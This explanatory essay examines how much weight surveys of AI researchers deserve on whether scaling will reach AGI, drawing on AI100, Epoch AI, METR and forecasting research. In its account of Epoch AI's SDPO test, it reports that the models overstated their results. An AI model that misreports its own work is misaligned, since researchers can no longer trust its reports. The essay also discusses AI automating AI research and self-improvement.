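|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Yes | Counts | Counts |
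| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Yes, but new | Arguable | Counts |
| Longer reasoning | Yes, but new | Arguable | Counts |
| Agent software | Yes, in simpler forms | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Training methods invented later | No | Doesn't count | Counts if they train neural networks |

If a company built AGI in 2030 from a large neural network, with reinforcement learning, agent software and two training methods invented in 2027, a respondent who told AAAI in 2025 that scaling was "unlikely" to produce AGI would have been right if they meant larger versions of existing models, but wrong if they meant that deep learning was a dead end. AAAI didn't ask respondents which they meant, so the 76% includes both groups.

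Events since the survey support the first respondent's view more than the second's. Developers changed their methods, as someone who doubted size alone would have expected. The changes mostly stayed within deep learning and worked quickly. But the strict claim hasn't had a fair test, because nobody spent the past two years only enlarging the models of early 2025. The newer methods gave better results for the money.

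The evidence is mixed for respondents who thought that AI needed more symbolic techniques. They could count agents that run programs and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 as a partial success for symbolic AI, although neural networks wrote the programs and found the proofs.

### Is scaling reaching its limits?

Some of the strongest recent support for the doubters comes from the November 2026 edition of the five-yearly panel report by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes its main conclusions. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but thinks it is now running into limits on data and computing power. As a result, the most advanced work is shifting toward reasoning and the computing power that models use when they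 run.

Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that new high-quality data is scarce and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. The study's panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". If that continues, investors could stop funding larger training runs before anyone finds out whether those runs would be enough to reach human-level AI.

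The AI100 and AAAI panels overlap. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who chaired the AI100 panel, was also one of the AAAI report's 24 authors, and Peter Norvig, another AI100 member, contributed to the AAAI report's chapter on AGI. So the panels' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

The AI100 conclusions also support the strict doubt much more than the broad one. A shortage of new text limits pretraining, but models can still train on problems with checkable answers, which requires no new human writing. The panel expects other methods to take over, and some people would call the growing use of reasoning a new stage of scaling. The panel also concludes that few people predicted where AI would be today and that, at the current pace, the next five years should be just as surprising. That pace would be unlikely to continue if the field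 had run out of ideas.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI models could invent a training method. The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave the research problem to models that had never seen the SDPO paper and let them run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best result was 15% of the improvement that SDPO gives.

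The fuller version by Owen (2026), which has the same title, reports that score for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for Claude Fable 5. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even with prior knowledge of SDPO.

This matters for scaling because reaching human-level AI may take a new idea, and the models were poor at finding one. But the test covers only one invention and a few models. It also compares the models with a human method that worked well enough to publish, when many researchers presumably tried other ideas that failed. To learn how far the models were behind an ordinary researcher, Epoch AI would need to give the same problem and budget to people who hadn't heard of SDPO.

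### Why did METR find faster progress at Anthropic?

A month after Epoch AI's test, METR published evidence that seems to point the other way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

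METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

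Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the new pace, or about 38%. If the new pace were 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, AI's share of it would be about 18%, and if it were 3, the share would be about 53%.

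This is evidence against the view that progress would soon slow down, but it doesn't show that larger models are enough. METR's finding concerns the acceleration. Growth in computing power may still drive much of the underlying progress, while AI helps researchers write code, run experiments and improve their methods. If better methods explain the acceleration, it is little evidence against the view that scaling alone won't be enough.

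The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News omits this detail from the opening summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), where it says simply that the company is developing its AI about twice as fast. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

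Both findings can be right. AI can save a researcher weeks of programming without being able to come up with SDPO. In that case AI speeds up progress while people still supply the ideas, and the size of the speed-up depends on how much of the work is having ideas. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Which researchers have changed their minds?

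In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI in five to ten years. By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years, and he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to *'It's Soon'*, an article in The Free Press Journal. In late 2025 he described DeepMind's work as about half scaling and half innovation, and expected AGI to need both. So he may have shortened his estimate because the innovations are arriving sooner than he expected, rather than because he now thinks scaling is enough.

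In 2025 Chollet similarly cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because reasoning models could adapt to problems that earlier language models could not. He had already argued that o3 succeeded because it worked differently from those earlier models, and he did not conclude that making them larger would have been enough.

By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most closely associated with scaling, has become more doubtful about it. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, now with much larger computers. His reasons were that pretraining data is finite and that models generalise far worse than people do. He still expected that within five to twenty years an AI would be able to learn as well as a person.

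Despite the success of language models, Yann LeCun still argues that making them larger can't supply what people and animals learn from the physical world, because text contains too little of it. Around the end of 2025, he left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment so that a system can plan its actions. World models are also neural networks, so his objection doesn't extend to deep learning as a whole.

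Gary Marcus has a more fundamental objection, that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic techniques. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that the new models did better partly because they could run computer code, a symbolic tool. On this view, the improvements support the sceptics, though others take them as evidence against the sceptics.

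These five people were not chosen at random, and several run companies that depend on their being right. But their positions show that we learn little from calling someone a "sceptic". Hassabis, Chollet, Sutskever and LeCun could all doubt that larger versions of early-2025 models would reach AGI, yet all four expect neural networks to be an important part of whatever does. Only Marcus's view would clearly make someone a doubter on both readings, and even that depends on whether a neural network with a code interpreter counts as deep learning.

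### What if scaled systems find the missing methods?

Larger models might fall short of AGI but still be able to invent whatever is missing. Suppose a company enlarges its existing systems and puts a million copies to work on AI research. After a year they discover a new way to learn, and a system that uses it reaches AGI. Doubters could say that scaling wasn't enough because AGI needed a new method, while believers could reply that scaling was all people had to do to get that method.

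AI is already doing part of this work. On OpenAI's test of how well its models can contribute to AI research, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or their weights, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 57.9% of the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

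But nobody has shown the central step, which is that AIDE²'s improved versions are better at making further improvements, even though it improved its own software seven times. Huxiu also notes that most agents in a test called AI4AI-Bench did not change the core learning algorithms, which a new approach to AI would probably have to change. People are still heavily involved in more routine work. AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with little human interaction, according to Huxiu. In one study of self-improving systems, checking the results accounted for at least three quarters of the cost.

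*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, self-sustaining feedback means that each gain produces another of the same size. Weaker feedback still speeds up progress, but only by a limited amount. At a fifth of that strength, a gain of 1 becomes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25, and at a tenth it becomes about 1.11.

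Naam, a futurist and novelist, wrote this in September and also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's estimate has since weakened the second argument, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute the first, because progress can double in speed once without continuing to speed up. AI could also prove the doubters wrong just by finding the few missing methods, without starting a runaway process.

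To see how much this affects a survey answer, consider an invented researcher with these expectations:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Larger versions of current systems become AGI | 10% |
| They don't, but they invent the missing method | 35% |
| People invent the missing method | 20% |
| AGI never arrives | 35% |

With the same beliefs about the future, this researcher would give scaling a 10% chance of reaching human-level AI if methods invented by AI don't count as scaling, and a 45% chance if they do. The first answer is at the bottom of ESPAI's "unlikely" range, and the second is in its "even chance" range.

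The scores differ just as much afterwards. Suppose "unlikely" means 25% and AI invents the missing method. The squared error used in a Brier score is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56 if the judges count this as a success for scaling, and 0.25² = 0.06, nine times smaller, if they don't.

The fairest test is probably whether people had to supply an essential idea. Someone who says that scaling won't be enough usually means that researchers will have to discover something else. That prediction would be wrong in substance if scaled-up systems made the discovery with no more than routine supervision, even though the final system used a new method. It would be right if researchers had the idea and AI only helped them test it.

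Real discoveries may fall between these cases. Alpöge and Claude both shaped the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a new training method could also come from both people and AI. Judges would need detailed records of who suggested what, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep those records secret.

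## How much weight do these surveys deserve?

The AAAI survey gives a moderate reason to doubt that larger versions of early-2025 models would be enough for AGI. It might reasonably lower an undecided reader's estimate from 50% to about 36%, but not to 5%. AI researchers understand the methods, but they have had little practice making forecasts like this one, and many of them probably make the same mistakes.

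### What do researchers know that other people don't?

Researchers see many failures that the public never hears about. Someone who has spent a year trying to make a model plan reliably knows which fixes didn't work, and may know whether a larger model failed in the same way.

Knowledge of a subject seems to help people forecast it. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* compares predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic and finds that experts were more accurate than laypeople, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. Being good with numbers didn't make up for knowing less about disease. The experts were still overconfident, since fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges they expected to be right 75% of the time.

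Averaging the answers can also remove some individual error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 30%, and five researchers say 10%, 20%, 35%, 45% and 60%. Their answers are off by 16 percentage points on average, but the average of their answers is 34%, which is off by only 4. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

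Averaging reduces error only if the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. If the five researchers had said 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 20%, the average would be 16%. That is 14 points too low, which is also the average error of the individual guesses.

### Are experts good at forecasting?

Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) recounts how, in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that distinguished analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock began asking experts for forecasts and spent almost 20 years checking them. Participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election, according to *Expert Political judgment*, Jason Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book.

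The experts in Tetlock's study forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, according to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Tetlock's explanation, quoted in the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting it righter*, was that experts are "too quick to jump to conclusions, too slow to change their minds".

Later work is more favorable to experts. The Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters* concludes that experts are probably not as uniformly bad at forecasting as early readers of Tetlock thought. In a fair comparison with expert analysts, amateur forecasters had an advantage of only 10%, which could have been chance. *Long range subjective probability* revisits questions Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of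 these questions could not be scored until 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can help with forecasts over 25 years on at least some slow-moving subjects.

Tetlock's result is weaker evidence against AI researchers than it may appear. A war can start because one leader misjudges another, whereas a language model's loss falls fairly smoothly as developers make the model larger. AI experts also did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, although both groups underestimated progress.

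But the date of AGI depends on politics as well as technology. A government could restrict large training runs, or investors could stop paying for them. Tetlock's result therefore seems more relevant to ESPAI's 2047 date than to whether a method would work with enough computing power. His experts mostly forecast events one to five years ahead, though, while many AI forecasts cover decades.

### When does intuition deserve trust?

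Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, while Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to contain reliable clues about what will happen, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

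Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, because they had seen many sick babies and soon learned which ones were infected. Political forecasters, by contrast, get feedback years later, if at all, and can usually find an excuse for a wrong forecast.

AI researchers meet the conditions in some of their work but not in all of it. The times in this table are rough:

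| Judgement | When the researcher learns the answer | Opportunities to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a training run is going wrong | Hours or days | Many each year |
| Whether the next model will pass a certain test | Months | A few each year |
| Whether current methods can reach AGI | Years or decades | None so far |

Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. An AI researcher may be excellent at explaining why a model failed, but have no special skill at judging whether a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power would fail too. The researcher may not notice the difference, because both judgements can feel equally certain. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

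Forecasting a technology also requires different knowledge from building it. An engineer has to find one design that works, while a forecaster has to consider designs nobody has thought of and how many people are looking for them.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting them. Something similar could happen in AI. If companies believe in scaling and spend nearly all their money on it, most advances will come from scaled systems, even if another approach would have done better.

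Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, not to careful analysis. A researcher who has spent months studying the question could do better than the conditions suggest, but few respondents have done that. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Some of the rest may still have thought enough to have their own views, which is how AI Impacts described the next answer down, "a lot", on a similar question about social impacts. But most respondents were giving quick opinions on a subject outside their daily work.

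### How does a poll differ from expert elicitation?

Engineers and policy analysts use a more demanding method to collect expert opinion, called expert elicitation. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan (2014) illustrates it with a colleague's estimate of the drive time to the airport. The colleague first says the drive could take at most 45 minutes. When the interviewer asks whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it.

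In a real elicitation, a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature may sit in and point out when an answer conflicts with published results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten those results, but more often they know them and have a reason to distrust them. A survey response of "unlikely" wouldn't show whether the expert had forgotten a result or had a good reason to reject it.

Morgan warns that many people know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. The more an outcome depends on human behaviour, and the less on well-tested scientific models, the more reason there is to question whether anyone can predict it. Much of Morgan's work concerns climate, where experts can reason from physical models. AI researchers have scaling laws for loss, but no tested model that connects loss to AGI. Their ability to predict is therefore more doubtful than a climate scientist's,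 even on the purely technical question.

Even specialists disagree about what words such as "unlikely" mean. When members of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000. Using numbers instead of words doesn't prevent overconfidence, however. Morgan cites 21 studies, with over 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the truth only 2% of the time but missed it much more often. Physicists have also been overconfident about the speed of light. For over two decades, the recommended range excluded the value they accept today.

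Elicitation also has a different aim from polling. Morgan chooses experts to cover every major view in a field, without representing how common each view is. He generally prefers to show their answers separately, because an average may match nobody's opinion. On the scaling question, we might learn more from a dozen long interviews than from the 76% figure, since interviews could reveal why each sceptic doubts scaling.

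### How many independent opinions are 475 answers?

AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and attend the same conferences. If a popular argument about scaling is wrong, many of them will make the same mistake, and surveying more of them won't make the results much more accurate.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of opinions. Suppose n people answer, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everybody makes the same error. If each person's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is:

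σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m people with unrelated errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 475 respondents and a correlation of 0.3, this is 475 / 143.2, or about 3.3. The table compares 150 people, a plausible number for AAAI's AGI questions, with all 475 who took the AAAI survey and the 2,778 in the 2023 ESPAI:

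| Correlation between errors | 150 people | 475 people | 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 475 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 83 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. At a correlation of 0.3, inviting another 2,000 people would barely raise it. Adding one equally well-informed person whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it from 3.3 to 4.3, if analysts gave that person almost a quarter of the total weight. In an ordinary average of 476 answers, that person's opinion would have almost no effect.

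The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Nobody can measure how correlated researchers' errors are on this question until the right answer is known, and agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since researchers could agree because they are right. The formula also treats every pair of respondents alike, though two students from the same laboratory probably have more in common than a roboticist in Japan and a logician in France.

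A sample of 475 is still much better than a sample of three for measuring what AI researchers think. The formula instead describes how much we can learn about AI from their average opinion.

### How far should the result move an undecided reader?

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. To apply it here, we need to estimate how likely such a sceptical survey result would be if scaling were enough to reach AGI and if it weren't.

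Suppose the chance that a survey would find most researchers doubtful about scaling is 40% if scaling is enough and 70% if it isn't. I put the first figure as high as 40% because researchers could all be wrong together, perhaps if the models of the time made embarrassing mistakes or the question was vague. The second is only 70% because researchers could have been swept up in enthusiasm for a method that was going to fail.

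Imagine 200 possible worlds. In 100 of them scaling is enough, and 40 of those produce a result this sceptical. In the other 100 it isn't enough, and 70 of those do. Scaling is therefore enough in 40 of the 110 worlds with a sceptical result, so a reader who started at 50% should move to about 36%.

Other assumptions give different answers:

| Chance of such a sceptical result if scaling is enough | If it isn't enough | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
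|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 70% | 18% | 46% | 77% |
| 40% | 70% | 12.5% | 36% | 70% |
| 20% | 70% | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

In the first row, researchers would be equally sceptical either way, so the survey provides no evidence. In the last row, they are almost never wrong as a group, which is hard to believe given their record with mathematics. In the middle three rows, a reader's starting point matters at least as much as the survey, so two readers who begin at 20% and 80% will still disagree strongly after seeing the same result.

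Treating the respondents as independent would greatly overstate the survey's evidence. Suppose each researcher's opinion is only slightly informative, with a 50% chance of doubting that scaling is enough if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. If 114 of 150 doubted it and their errors were unrelated, a reader who started with a 50% probability that scaling is enough would end up at about one in 345,000. Reducing the evidence proportionally, from 150 opinions to 3.3, gives about 43% instead.

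The same caution applies to a second survey, from 2022, in which 83% of language researchers rejected a similar claim about scaling. If we treated this as independent evidence of the same strength, the estimate would fall from 36% to 25%. But anyone who has seen one of these results should expect the other. Given the first result, the second might have had an 80% chance if scaling is enough and a 90% chance if it isn't. With those numbers, the estimate falls only to 34%.

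How much the survey should change a reader's view also depends on what they already know. Someone who has studied the arguments about data, reasoning and planning has already considered many of the respondents' reasons, and would count them twice if they adjusted fully for the survey. Someone who knows nothing about AI has more to learn from the result. Any reader today should also consider what has happened since early 2025, which the respondents couldn't.

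### Do respondents have an interest in the answer?

Many academics can't afford large training runs, and some have built careers on methods that scaling might make obsolete. It is also easier to justify a grant for a new approach if current methods seem about to fail.

Company employees may own shares whose value depends on scaling. Their employers need to persuade investors to pay for data centres, and Wladawsky-Berger quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of the grandest claims have "at least one eye on marketing". Either group can also have the opposite motive. An academic may exaggerate AI's prospects to attract funding, and a company that sells small models has a reason to call large ones a waste of money.

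Probably few people lie in an anonymous survey that can't affect their income. Self-interest is more likely to influence which career people choose, whom they talk to and which arguments they examine closely. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found in its first results no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is some evidence that employment doesn't greatly affect beliefs, although LEAP's questions weren't about whether scaling is enough.

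Instead of ignoring people with an interest, we can give more weight to answers that go against it. These invented numbers treat academics and company staff symmetrically:

| Respondent | Chance of answering "likely" if scaling is enough | If it isn't enough | Reader's estimate after "likely" | Reader's estimate after "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| Company employee | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |

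The reader starts at 50% in each case. The estimate moves 17 points when a company employee is doubtful (down) or an academic is optimistic (up), and 7 points when an academic is doubtful (down) or an employee is optimistic (up). AAAI could have made this comparison possible by publishing the scaling answers separately for academic and corporate respondents.

### Are other sources better?

Superforecasters have an incentive to be accurate, because organisers score their forecasts. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score by 2025. Forecasters weren't always too cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Adding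 a fixed amount of optimism to every technology forecast would be a mistake.

The tournament also does little to show whose long-term forecasts to believe. Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so selecting the best short-run forecasters wouldn't have favoured either side.

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and a contract's price serves as a probability. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about one million contracts and forecasts, found them well calibrated overall: events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, not decades.

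Prediction markets work best for questions such as whether a US bank will fail by the end of the month. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 markets that monitor such risks. Unless the platform pays interest, the price of a contract on AGI in 20 years is hard to interpret. At 4% a year, 46 cents grows to a dollar in 20 years, so even someone certain that AGI would arrive shouldn't pay more than 46 cents for a contract that pays a dollar then. A price of 46 cents could therefore mean anything from serious doubt to certainty. Traders would also need a judge to decide whether a system was AGI and whether scaling had produced it.

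Insiders can also trade on what they know. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) describes an investigation into a surge of bets on the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize hours before the announcement. Such bets can make a price more accurate, but they also discourage outsiders from taking part.

Trend extrapolation, which continues a line through past data, isn't itself biased by a career or shareholdings, although the person who chooses the data may be. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that continued the current trend, and even the median forecast didn't clearly beat it. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such a formula. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas also often beat human judgment when the clues are weak because formulas use the same clues in the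 same way every time.

But someone has to decide which trend to extrapolate. Extrapolating benchmark scores may predict next year's score without showing whether human-level AI will require a new method. Forecasts from formal models of AGI vary even more than people's forecasts do. Grace and colleagues list models with median dates ranging from 2052 to after 3000.

Company insiders may know whether the latest increase in scale helped as much as expected, but outsiders can rarely check what they say, and colleagues who work on the same system may share blind spots.

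| Source | Main strength | Incentives | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Wide technical knowledge | Careers, grants and shares, but no reward for accuracy | Little practice at long-range forecasts |
| Superforecasters | Scored records | Reputation for accuracy | Can miss a sudden change in the pace of a field |
| Prediction markets | Quick response to news | Money for being right | Distant or vaguely defined events |
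| Trend extrapolation | Consistency | None, apart from those of the analyst | New methods and limits not yet visible in the data |
| Company insiders | Unpublished evidence | Shares, salaries and secrecy | Shared assumptions within a company |

AI systems have become another alternative. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Alexander, it is still unclear how well this skill extends to other kinds of question, including conditional ones. This matters here because "Would scaling be enough if nobody invented a new method?" is a conditional question.

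A small group of accurate forecasters can do better than a larger crowd. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also recommends small, select groups for human forecasters, and Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* describes 62 studies in which weighting experts by their measured performance generally beat weighting them equally. ESPAI and AAAI give every respondent the same weight. They could add a few questions that will have answers within a year, then report the long-range views of the most accurate respondents separately. Given the tournament's results, those views might not differ from the other respondents' views.

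### What are the surveys good for?

Surveys are good at disproving claims of consensus. AI Impacts makes this argument about risk: people had often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and ESPAI showed otherwise. The AAAI result similarly shows that AI researchers neither all expect scaling to produce AGI nor all reject the idea, since 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" and 24% didn't. These conclusions hold even if the respondents are poor forecasters.

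Surveys can also track changes in opinion, especially when organisers return to the same people. LEAP repeated its question about how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than one level. The average rose slightly, but some individual forecasts rose or fell a lot. Such comparisons also cancel out any error that stays constant, such as one caused by the wording of a question.

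When someone uses a single survey round to set a date for AGI or to decide whether scaling will work, the errors from question wording, missing answers and mistakes that respondents share don't cancel out, and a larger sample removes none of them. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and says the best response is often to study the subject more thoroughly.

A rough estimate can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $10 billion if scaling led to AGI and nothing if it didn't. The preparations are worthwhile if the probability is above 10%, so it makes no difference whether the right figure is 22% or 46%. If the preparations cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and the government would need better evidence than a survey can provide.
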